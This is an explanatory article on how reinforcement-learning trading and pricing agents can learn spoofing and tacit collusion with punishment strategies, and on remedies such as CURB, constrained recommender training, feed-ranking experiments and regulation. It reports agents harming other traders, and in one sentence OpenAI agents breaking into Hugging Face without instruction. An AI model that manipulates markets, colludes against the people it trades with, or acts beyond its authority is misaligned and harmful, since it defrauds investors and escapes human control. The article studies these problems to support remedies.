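Two firms' programs could place identical orders for different reasons. At the first, a trader tells the programmer to post large orders and cancel them. At the second, the developers ask only for high profits and low inventory, and the program learns to place the same orders through training. Other traders suffer the same harm in both cases, but only at the first firm did someone mean to mislead them. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's view that a developer in the second situation may not be liable under American rules.

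Looking for something like intent inside the program may not help. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, the program sometimes does better if another trader accepts its large order, because it can then resell the shares quickly at a profit. In their example based on Amazon, the manipulative sequence was optimal only in this situation. Such a program benefits when the order is filled, so it would not meet a definition based on intent to cancel, yet the order still tilts the book. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in slides titled *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, argue that the American definition is too narrow for this reason. They also count sequences in which the large order expires.

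European Union law depends less on intent. Its Market Abuse Regulation covers algorithmic orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, so a regulator can look at the effect of the orders. Separate EU rules require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour. Without such a requirement, a law based on intent gives firms a reason to avoid testing, because a firm that sees its agent manipulate a simulated market and deploys it anyway can no longer plead ignorance.

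The question became more pressing after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without human instruction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks how regulators would respond to a similar incident in finance. He also asks whether anything could replace scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, if no person is behind a financial crime.

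### No documented live case

There appears to be no documented case of a learning agent teaching itself to manipulate prices in a live market. *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the Bank of England's warning as a hazard because no incident had yet occurred.

This is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Exchange records show orders, cancellations and trades, but not whether a person wrote the strategy or a program learned it. An investigator who found a suspicious pattern would need the firm's code and training records to tell which, and a firm that had never tested for manipulation might not know either.

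## Trading agents that learn to collude

An agent that manipulates prices profits from moves that its own trades cause. Several agents can also take money from other traders just by competing less hard with one another, even if nobody instructs them to cooperate. When the same agents meet repeatedly, each can maximise its own reward by competing less aggressively.

Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 a day if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 15 that day and the other earns 3. An agent that counts only today's profit will charge the low price whatever the other does. Both then end up there, in what economists call a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. But suppose that a cut by either shop leads both to charge the low price from the next day on. The discounted totals are then

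keeping the price high: 10/(1 − γ)

cutting it: 15 + 6γ/(1 − γ)

Keeping the price high earns more than undercutting whenever the discount factor γ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. With a long horizon, a pricing agent's expected return includes the losses from a price war next week, just as a recommender's includes the value of a user's visit next month. Economists call the resulting high prices tacit collusion, which competition law may not cover because the law mostly targets explicit agreements.

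### The price cut and its punishment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple Q-learning agents can find such an arrangement by trial and error. Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to supply. Each firm's agent chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.9. The monopoly price would maximise the firms' joint profit, but each agent's reward is its own firm's profit. The state is both firms' previous prices, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agents choose prices at random at first and explore less as training goes on.

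The researchers measured the outcome as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 100% for a perfect cartel. It came to between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in the experiment they studied most closely.

High prices alone could mean that the agents had failed to learn to undercut each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in the next period. For example, it went from 1.78 to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut typically reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3–4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

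The agents never learned to threaten a permanent price war, though it would be a harsher threat. Because they explore, one of them would eventually have cut its price at random and trapped both in the war.

The collusion mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and much of that may come from rounding prices to the 15 allowed values. The gain was also small for agents with no memory of past prices. Adding competitors reduced it less than one might expect, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

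Training was slow, though, and with typical settings the agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That is 2,300 years if firms change prices daily, or ten days if they change them every second.

### Speculators with private information

Shops can see each other's prices, while a trader often sees only a market price that mixes everyone's orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied whether collusion can survive this. They adapted a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which a new asset trades in each period and expires at the end of it. The market contains:

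- **Speculators**, two in the main experiments, who know what the asset will pay.
- **Noise traders**, who place random orders.
- **Information-insensitive investors**, who buy more when the price is below the asset's average value and don't ask why it is low. They could be retail investors who trade on price charts.
- **A market maker**, who sees the combined orders of speculators and noise traders but cannot tell them apart, and who sets the price to limit both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

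Suppose the asset is worth 11 this period against an average of 10, and each unit that speculators buy raises the price by 0.01. Without noise, the outcomes are:

| Speculators' behaviour | Units bought | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33.3 each | 10.67 | 11.1 each |
| Both hold back | 25 each | 10.50 | 12.5 each |
| Only one holds back | 25 and 37.5 | 10.63 | 9.4 and 14.1 |

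If both speculators hold back, each earns an eighth more profit, but either can earn even more by ordering more while the other holds back. When both hold back, the price is also less informative, because it moves only halfway to the true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

Dou and colleagues used Q-learning agents as the speculators. Each agent observed the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, then chose one of 15 order sizes. Its reward was its own profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The market maker kept re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, continuing each one until no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. If each period lasted a day, even the fastest simulation would represent more than 50,000 years of trading, so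 real agents would need to learn in a simulator or use a much faster method.

### Punishment when prices are clear

With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the agents captured about 75% of the possible gain and earned about 10% more than competing speculators would. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively for one period, it gained and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

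A random order could set off the same response, although neither agent had cheated, if it moved the price by more than a certain amount. Smaller moves had no effect, and all larger ones led to similar punishment. This is a price-trigger strategy, which economists first described for human cartels whose members cannot see each other's sales. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from what the agents observed, the profit gain fell to zero, which is strong evidence that reactions to past prices sustained the collusion.

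The agents learn this without any concept of a rival. Early in training, when the other agent acts at random, aggressive trading looks best in every state. Both agents therefore start by trading aggressively, which produces large price moves and low profits. They learn that the state after a large move has a low value. Aggressive trading after a modest move leads back to that state, so the estimated value of trading aggressively there keeps falling until restraint looks better. The agents end up holding back after modest price moves and trading aggressively after large ones.

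### Restraint by mistake when prices are noisy

When noise was high, the agents did not react to a forced deviation, yet they still earned more than speculators would earn by competing. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning error they call over-pruning.

Suppose a large order earns 12 on average and a small one 10, and an agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If noise turns one large order into a loss of 88, the estimate for large orders falls from 12 to 2. The agent then switches to small orders, so only rare exploration can correct the estimate. If noise instead produces a profit of 112, the estimate rises to 22, the agent keeps placing large orders, and later results bring the estimate back towards 12. Unlucky results therefore distort estimates for longer than lucky ones, and the effect is strongest for large orders because their profits are noisier.

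An agent that wrongly avoids large orders loses some profit, but it gains more if its rival makes the same mistake. Better learning removes most of this gain. In the high-noise market, the profit gain was 80–90% when the agents gave the most weight to each new result and only 10–20% when they gave the least. A firm could profit by upgrading its agent while its rival's stayed crude, which ought to discourage both firms from keeping crude agents. But when the researchers let the agents also learn how much weight to give new results, both agents in a pair could still settle on crude methods.

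The two forms of collusion respond differently to the discount factor and the number of speculators. A higher discount factor strengthened collusion based on price triggers but had almost no effect on over-pruning. With more speculators, the profit gain eventually fell in the low-noise market but rose in the high-noise one. Dou and colleagues describe both results as consistent with their theory, although it predicts a fall in both markets.

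### What the other traders lose

Dou and colleagues report that both forms of collusion make the market less liquid, prices less informative and mispricing larger. Their charts show the size of each effect. By the arithmetic of the example above, a profit gain of 75% means that the price moves about 58% of the way to the true value, compared with 67% under competition.

In the low-noise market, each speculator earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Most of that loss would have occurred without collusion, since competing speculators would have earned about 49 each. In the high-noise market, the speculators again earned about 54 each, with 88 of the total coming from those investors and 20 from noise traders.

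In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that noise traders become the main source of collusive profits when a market is very noisy. In the simulations, this happened only at an even higher level of noise, where noise traders lost about 125 and the information-insensitive investors made a small profit.

### Two agents selling the same shares

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, tested agents that execute large orders. Two agents each have to sell 100 shares over ten steps. Every sale lowers the price both agents get at that step and, by half as much, all later prices. Each agent does better by selling before the other pushes the price down, but if both hurry, their sales fall in the same early steps and both receive less for their shares.

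In a two-step version with the paper's impact settings, each agent has an incentive to sell more in the first step. If both sell 50 shares at each step, each loses 25.00 to market impact. If one sells 58 in the first step, its cost falls to 24.79 and the other's rises to 25.40. When both compete this way, each sells about 56 in the first step and loses 25.19.

Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a deep reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each agent had its own network and was rewarded only for its own cash. It observed past prices and its own past trades, but not the other agent's. In all ten pairs, both agents ended with costs below the Nash benchmark, though above the level of perfect cooperation. They sold less in the opening steps than competing agents would.

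To find out why neither agent deviated, the researchers first trained new agents against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule. Every new agent found a cheaper way to sell, so deviating would be profitable if the other agent didn't respond. They then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of this cheaper schedule and let both continue normally. The other agent sold more at steps two to five and less later, which lowered the price while the deviator still had shares to sell. In every pair, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating.

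The researchers found other selling schedules that would have earned the responding agent more while hurting the deviator less, so selling faster was not its most profitable response to the lower price. This supports the idea that the agent was punishing the deviator, though it may instead have learned poorly how to act in a situation it rarely meets.

The main limitation is that the simulated price had almost no random movement. Its volatility was 10⁻⁹, so an agent could in effect calculate the other's trades from the price. Selling one extra share lowers the next price by only 0.001, from a starting level of 10, and the punishing response changed sales by roughly a tenth of a share per step or less. Ordinary price movements would easily hide both. With so little noise, repeated tests of the same pair are also nearly identical, so the 10,000 test cases amount to evidence from only ten pairs,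 each tested with the roles both ways round.

Koulouris and Campajola also found that deviations of this kind became rarer from about episode 18,000 of 40,000, as one would expect if punishment deterred them. But the training schedule kept reducing random exploration until episode 30,000, which would also make unusual first trades rarer.

### Whether it is really collusion

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, while Dou and colleagues say that their agents have no agreement, communication or intent. In his view, traders who each pursue their own profit and end up trading cautiously are behaving as traders ordinarily do.

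The economists reply that they define collusion by behaviour. For Calvano and colleagues, it requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes high prices worth keeping. The low-noise speculators meet that definition, and calling the outcome ordinary does not make it harmless to the investors on the other side. Over-pruning does not meet it, because nobody punishes anyone. Dou and colleagues include over-pruning by using a broader definition, which requires only profits above the competitive level and a chance to gain by deviating at others' expense. Brown's complaint is stronger here, since "a shared mistake that happens to be profitable" would describe the same result. The law faces a similar difficulty with manipulation, where intent is hard to prove if a program learned the strategy.

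Other researchers doubt that even apparent punishment is evidence of strategy. Koulouris and Campajola cite work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showing that agents can earn profits above the competitive level merely because they explore too little or stop too soon. An older experiment described by Calvano and colleagues also supports this doubt. Short-sighted agents with no memory held back output even more than far-sighted ones, although they could neither punish a rival nor anticipate punishment.

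Calvano and colleagues answer that their agents were close to optimal. In about half of the sessions, both agents played a best response to each other, and on average they missed only 0.2% of the profit available. Koulouris and Campajola checked that their agents had tried trades above and below the competitive amount at every step where they had a choice.

The learning method also affects how competitively agents behave. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, cite a 2024 study by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler in which deep reinforcement learning agents set prices closer to the competitive level than simple Q-learners do. The ten PPO pairs show that agents using deep methods don't always compete, but those pairs could see each other's trades unusually clearly.

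Tran and Yu also ran Q-learners in a version of Kyle's market. The agents captured 46% of the possible profit gain, yet a rival never reacted when one of them deviated, and deviating was profitable. Short-sighted agents traded even less. The effect disappeared when Tran and Yu changed the learning rule to update the estimates for orders the agent had not placed, which supports the over-pruning explanation. According to Dou and colleagues' theory, price triggers cannot work without information-insensitive investors. This market had none, so the experiment doesn't test collusion through price triggers.

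### Language models as traders and price-setters

Tran and Yu (October 2026) mainly studied language models. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate for a period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so differences came almost entirely from the deviation.

They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, to set prices with GRPO, the algorithm that Kuaishou adapted for OneRec. A model trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored its rival. Training against two scripted rivals gave more interesting results:

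| Rival in training | Profit when later paired with a copy | Response to a 10% price cut | Result for the cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model's last price | 1.50 times competitive | None | Gains |
| Often undercuts | 1.49 times competitive | Matches it in full | Loses |

Prices and profits were almost the same in both cases, but only the model trained against the undercutting rival punished price cuts. It had learned to match prices because doing so was profitable in training, and this happened to protect collusion when it was paired with a copy of itself. The protection was weak, as only four of nine training runs produced it and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

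No language model learned to wage the price war that would have stopped its rival from undercutting it, although doing so would have been profitable. In each run, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When the researchers forced a price war into one response in ten, the model learned to use it, but mostly in situations like those where they had forced it. Simple Q-learners, which try every price, learned to wage the price war in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience as the language models.

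Models that received only instructions, without this training, rarely punished rivals. Among the models that set prices, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 clearly responded to rivals' price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. No trading model punished a rival unless told to, and GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. Several pricing models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated, so the models' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour. These results do not rule out collusion by stronger models, because the trained models were small and Tran and Yu tested no frontier models from companies other than OpenAI.

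### German petrol stations

The best evidence outside simulation comes from petrol stations rather than securities markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how each one set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, they used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to estimate the effect.

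Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted. If margins had risen because the software predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated that margins rose 9% at stations with competitors, and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted.

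The pattern is consistent with software that softens competition, but it does not show how the software does this. The researchers inferred from prices which stations had adopted the software and did not inspect the programs, so the stations may not have used reinforcement learning. No one forced a station to cut its price to see whether its neighbours would punish it.

Collusion is also much easier among petrol stations than on a stock exchange. A station has a few fixed neighbours, and its operator can see at once which of them has cut its price. On an exchange, many traders usually act anonymously, and a price move may come from a rival, a noise trader or real news. If colluding speculators leave a share mispriced, any other informed trader can profit by correcting it, whereas a new competitor to colluding petrol stations needs land and time to build. Dou and colleagues report a warning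 by Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input. That is a regulator's observation, and no study discussed here has measured learned collusion in a live securities market.

### Training agents not to retaliate

If punishment sustains collusion, a developer could train agents not to punish. Koulouris and Campajola describe a method called CURB, which Karthik Sivachandran and Rohan Paleja published in 2026. It penalises an agent for changing its behaviour in response to past play. It also adds artificial training examples in which an agent deviates and nobody retaliates, to make competing look more profitable. In experiments on price and quantity competition, CURB reduced collusive outcomes, and agents retaliated less strongly in forced-deviation tests.

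Applying this to trading would be harder, because a good trading agent has many legitimate reasons to react to past prices. An agent selling a large order should change its plan if the price suddenly falls, and a penalty that treated this as retaliation would make it trade worse. CURB also has no obvious way to fix over-pruning, where there is no retaliation to penalise and the agents instead need to learn more accurately. In either case, fixing the agent may reduce the firm's profit, so the firm has little reason to do it unless a regulator or an exchange requires it.

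## Correcting the reward and limiting the system

CURB's penalty for retaliation changes what an agent maximises. Other remedies keep the reward the same and limit what a system can do to increase it. These limits bound the damage, but the system may still get the most reward by operating right at them. The remedies also differ in how much they cost a company, which largely determines whether it will adopt them voluntarily.

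### A floor under the other signals

A video service that wants long viewing, but not at any price, can set a minimum for satisfaction instead of guessing how much weight satisfaction deserves. If W is average viewing, S is average satisfaction and C is the floor, the task is to maximise W while keeping S at or above C. The standard method is to maximise the Lagrangian,

W + λ(S − C)

where the multiplier λ acts as a price on satisfaction. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

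new λ = λ + η(C − S), or 0 if that is negative

Here η is a small step size. The price rises while satisfaction is below the floor and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose cliffhangers make up a share x of the feed. Average viewing is 60 + 20x − 10x² minutes a day, and satisfaction is 50 − 20x points. A system that maximised viewing alone would show only cliffhangers, giving 70 minutes of viewing and 30 points of satisfaction. With a satisfaction floor of 40 points, λ settles at 0.5, half the feed is cliffhangers, and viewing is 67.5 minutes. Raising the floor by one more point would reduce viewing by about half a minute a day, which is the rate λ measures.

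Once λ has settled, the system is maximising an ordinary weighted sum. The constraint's advantage is that the weight adjusts when conditions change. Suppose satisfaction fell by 3 points for every mix of content. A system with a fixed weight of 0.5 would keep the same feed, and satisfaction would drop to 37. With the constraint, λ would rise to 0.65 and reduce cliffhangers to 35% of the feed, which would restore satisfaction to 40 points but lose another 1.7 minutes.

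Companies don't always use this advantage. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) kept the multiplier fixed because its developers found it hard to decide where to set the floor. Wu (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, also turns constraints into a weighted sum and reports that fixed weights often required a new search.

Rare signals cause a further problem. Every video produces some watch time, but a user may watch dozens without sharing one, so a value function trained on the sum of both learns mostly about watch time. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, dealt with this at Kuaishou by training a separate value function for each signal. They first train one policy to maximise interactions such as shares, then train a second to maximise watch time while staying close to the first. With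 one kind of interaction, the ideal second policy is proportional to

π₂(a|s) × exp(A/λ)

where π₂ is the interaction policy and A is how much more watch time video a brings than the policy's average. Suppose the interaction policy would show a short sketch 80% of the time and a long film 20%, and the film's A is higher by 1. The new policy shows the film 22% of the time when λ is 10, 40% when λ is 1 and 97% when λ is 0.2.

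In a live test, Kuaishou compared this method with an ordinary Lagrangian one and with the interaction policy alone. The changes are relative to the platform's usual ranking model, which did not use reinforcement learning:

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
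| Two-stage | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method did better than the ordinary one on every measure, and Kuaishou adopted it. But comments still fell, because staying close to another policy does not guarantee a minimum level for any measure. The team trained the models for a couple of days and measured them within one day, which is too short a time to reveal harm that develops slowly.

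Kuaishou's decision was easy because watch time rose too. Its secondary signals are also forms of engagement, so the method balances several proxies without adding a better one. Requiring a minimum score on survey answers would come closer to correcting the measure, but the company would choose the minimum and could set it low enough to meet without giving anything up.

### Weights learned from a later outcome

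A company can also choose the weights by their effect on a long-run outcome. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) describe how the Indian social media company ShareChat does this. They treat a set of ranking weights as an action and a "North Star" measure, such as retention or growth, as its reward. The system tries randomly varied weights and learns which ones lead to the highest reward.

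In the example of items A and B, B scores higher than A once the weight on the predicted chance of return passes 20 minutes. The staff don't know the right weight, but if they gave different users different weights and followed them long enough, they would find that users with weights above 20 minutes spent an average total of 80 minutes, compared with 50 for the rest.

With many possible weights, some will look good by luck, so ShareChat's method compares pessimistic estimates. Suppose one set of weights raised retention by 0.10% with a standard error of 0.03%, and another, tried on far fewer users, raised it by 0.30% with a standard error of 0.30%. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors leaves +0.05% and −0.19%, so the system picks the first set. These lower bounds usually assume normally distributed errors. Jeunen and colleagues found that the bounds cover the true value less often than they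 should, and added a correction that depends on the policy being evaluated.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* reports support for the method from simulations, offline tests and live experiments, and ShareChat deployed it. A company has good reason to adopt such a method because it already wants growth. The method corrects a bad guess about how likes or shares relate to retention, but not a bad choice of North Star metric. For example, if arguments bring people back, the system will learn to weight replies heavily.

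### Keeping a new policy close to the old one

When nobody fully trusts the reward, developers can limit how far training moves the policy. Meta did this informally when it kept the learned term below 8% of its auction score. The usual formal measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ π(a|s) × log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)]

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the old one and the sum runs over all the items. D is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly if the new policy favours items that the old one rarely showed.

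Suppose 1% of recommendations in some situation are harmful, and developers cap D at 0.02. Even if the reward strongly favours harmful items, the new policy can show them at most 3.6% of the time. But if the developers then measure D from that new policy and train again under the same cap, the share can reach 7.8%, and after a third round 14%. Measuring D from a fixed policy prevents this drift, but the fixed policy goes out of date as new videos and users arrive. Either way, the limit also preserves the original policy's faults.

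Long-running holdout groups can reveal this kind of drift. The company picks some users at random and keeps them on an old version for months while everyone else gets each update. Suppose 80% of users return each week and every release lowers that by 0.01 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the effect of one release would take about 250 million users in each group. After 50 releases, the total drop is 0.5 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 100,000 users in each group.

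A holdout shows that something went wrong, but not which release caused it. It also misses harm that reaches both groups. When European political parties turned to attacks to suit Facebook's ranking, users on an old version would have seen those attacks too. And if the company compares only time spent, it will count compulsive use as an improvement.

Companies have a commercial reason to check whether they are slowly losing users, but less reason to measure sleep or anxiety in a holdout experiment. The results could be used as evidence against them, as Meta's research on teenagers' late-night use was in New Mexico.

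### Changing the order of real feeds

Moving a post down the feed is milder than deleting it but still reduces the attention it gets. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that moving a post from the top of a simulated Reddit feed to between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of engagement by about 40%. People's ratings of its quality did not detectably change.

Researchers can use browser extensions to test such changes on real platforms without the company's permission. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged those with at least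 four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

Users who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, but the two results support each other because seeing fewer posts and seeing more had opposite effects. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello notes that the sample included only people who used X in a browser and were willing to have their feeds altered.

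The 2024 preprint found no significant effect on engagement. But according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the version later published in *Science* found that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, although they engaged with a slightly larger share of what they saw.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. For up to six months around the same election, 9,386 people used Facebook, X and Reddit with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted toxic ones. The others added news from reliable sources, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or political posts likely to interest both parties. The average effects were:

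| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between own and other party | −1.5 degrees |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of users' experiences | −0.038 standard deviations |

The gap in warmth shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, so the figure is not directly comparable with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees. The evidence for the drop in hostility is also weaker than the size of the study suggests. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, and with ten independent tests there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the 5% threshold by luck. The estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

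The increase on X is the most useful finding for persuading a company, because it suggests that X's ranking was not even maximising time spent. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones offered the best trade-off, reducing hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening users' experiences. Adding news reduced hostility by about as much, but users liked the result less.

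Researchers have more control on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment there with 2,000 users. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the 2024 election and nearly 80% after it. A third feed limited the influence of very frequent posters and demoted toxic posts. After the election, people using this third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people using the engagement ranking. Although the engagement ranking showed people more outrage, it did not significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared.

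### Side effects and lost users

Hiding toxic content can harm the people it is meant to protect. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no such effect.

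The researchers' best explanation for the harm is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The hidden arguments often involved people the user knew or a political side they belonged to, and the harm was greater for users whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people than from big accounts. This is one fairly small study, and it hid posts entirely instead of moving them down. But a designer who penalised toxicity in the reward would have seen toxicity fall and assumed that users were better off.

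Toxic posts also earn platforms money. McCrosky and Stalinski (2025) report that hiding them for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube reduced advertising impressions and time spent, and made users' own posts less toxic. According to ProMarket, users made up some of the lost time on other platforms, such as Reddit. A company that hides toxic posts when its rivals don't therefore loses business to them, while some of the benefit goes to the rivals' users.

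Giving users more control over their feeds is cheaper for platforms. Piccardi points to tools such as Bonsai, which re-ranks feeds, and says that Bluesky and X are moving towards more user control. But most people keep the default. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of nearly 5,000 American X users recruited in 2023, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

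Switching to a chronological feed may also come too late to undo the algorithm's effects. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned these users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off did not move opinions back, because people kept following the conservative activists they had followed while it was on. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between the parties, so a chronological feed is a poor substitute for demoting hostile posts.

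### Controls on trading algorithms

Financial regulators mostly leave the reward to the firm and limit what its program can do. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms to test trading algorithms away from the live market before using or substantially updating them. Firms must also set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions, block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and monitor trading in real time. They must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Britain carried these rules over into its own law when it left the EU.

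In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A working kill switch could have prevented most of that loss.

These controls help much less when an agent works as intended but has learned the wrong thing. A position limit that halves the size of the strategy that gains 1 on most days and loses 150 on the rest only halves its losses. The strategy still loses money on average, and it looks just as good as before. Limits don't necessarily make manipulation unprofitable either. In the earlier round trip with square-root impact, reducing every trade to a quarter of its size cuts the largest holding from 4 units to 1. The gain from the price moves falls to an eighth (from 17θ to about 2.13θ), but the temporary costs fall to a sixteenth (from 12.75θ to about 0.80θ). The round trip still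 makes about 1.33θ, down from 4.25θ, and the agent can repeat it.

Testing could catch manipulative strategies, but only in a simulator whose other traders react to the agent. A firm that retrains its agent every night also has to decide when the retrained agent counts as a substantial update. EU law requires firms to monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation, even though the manipulation may be profitable.

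### Laws on feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems pose, including to children and to users' mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission has used the law against designs it considers addictive. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that gave users points for activities such as watching videos. In February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law by not adequately assessing or reducing the risk of compulsive use from infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender. The Commission said that TikTok might have to change the recommender. TikTok rejected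 the finding and can contest it or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

Of these legal approaches, only the European one could require a better reward, because a regulator can ask what a platform optimises and whether its own research shows harm. Meta's settlement with 47 American states, by contrast, mainly limits time and notifications. But the European approach depends on a risk assessment by the company, which has an incentive to measure risk in ways that make it look small.

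American states have written narrower rules. California's law, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving children an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. This covers most feeds that select posts using information about the user, but not a list of posts from followed accounts. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. Until the end of 2026, the ban applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a child. From 1 January 2027, platforms must take reasonable steps to determine users' ages. New York passed a similar law in 2024. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules, which appeared in draft in September 2025.

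Because such laws apply to every platform, a company that complies does not lose children's viewing time to a rival that keeps its personalised feed. But the laws restrict personalisation regardless of which reward the system optimises. A feed that used a child's past survey answers to choose posts the child would be glad to have seen could need the same parental consent as one built to maximise watch time. The laws therefore give platforms no reason to develop the better feed.
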